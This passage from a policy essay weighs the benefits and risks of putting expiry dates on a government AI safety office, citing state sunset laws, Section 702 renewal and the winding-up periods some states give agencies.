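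An old agency may also grow too close to the industry it oversees. To prevent this, William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, proposed to President Roosevelt that the government abolish every agency within ten years of creating it. Roosevelt laughed and did not act on the proposal. An AI office that relies on companies for voluntary access and experienced staff might be especially vulnerable to growing too close to them.

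Another reason for an expiry date is that an office designed for the AI models of 2026 may have the wrong powers, experts or host by 2036. The date forces legislators to revisit an outdated law they would otherwise leave alone.

The information-sharing law is a fair test of this argument, with mixed results. Daniel wants Congress to add new AI threats to it, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The approaching deadline prompted new drafts, and the House version would add a definition of AI. But more than a year after the original expiry date, Congress had passed only short extensions.

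Expiry also gives legislators more control over the executive. Baugus and Bose think this is the main reason states keep their sunset laws even when the laws close few agencies. Once an agency exists, it tends to follow the governor's wishes. The legislature could threaten its funding, but the agency is usually part of a larger department, and few people believe a threat to defund the whole department. A sunset date lets legislators single out the agency and demand changes in return for renewal.

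Section 702, a federal surveillance power, shows how an expiry date can help critics seek changes to a law. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, which can include messages to and from Americans. The law expired in June 2026, but court orders allow collection to continue until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). Privacy campaigners want any renewal to require a warrant before officials search for Americans' messages. Without an expiry date, they would have much less chance of getting a vote on that requirement. Supporters of the power may still avoid the vote by attaching the renewal to a bill that has to pass.

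The same bargaining power could have helped members of Congress in August 2026, when they asked why the US AI office had stopped publishing its assessments. If the office's authority had been about to expire, they could have demanded publication as a condition of renewal.

But this works only if the administration wants to keep the office. A government that disliked the office's findings could refuse the deal and let the office expire, without having to defend closing it. So a sunset clause gives legislators the least power when safety testers most need their help. Companies that disliked the tests would also benefit, because blocking a renewal is easier than getting a repeal passed.

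A legislature can keep some of the benefits of expiry while reducing this danger. It could set an end date only for the parts of the law most likely to become outdated, such as the list of attacks to test for or the definition of a "frontier" model, and leave the office itself permanent. It could also guarantee a vote on renewal, so that one senator couldn't block the vote by delaying until the law expired.

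If the office itself must have an end date, a winding-up period would help. Texas agencies get a year to wind up, and Colorado General Assembly guidance describes a similar period for the state's regulatory bodies. The chemical inspectors had to stop at once. With an extra year, they could have worked until July 2024, and Congress would have had time to vote after its summer break.
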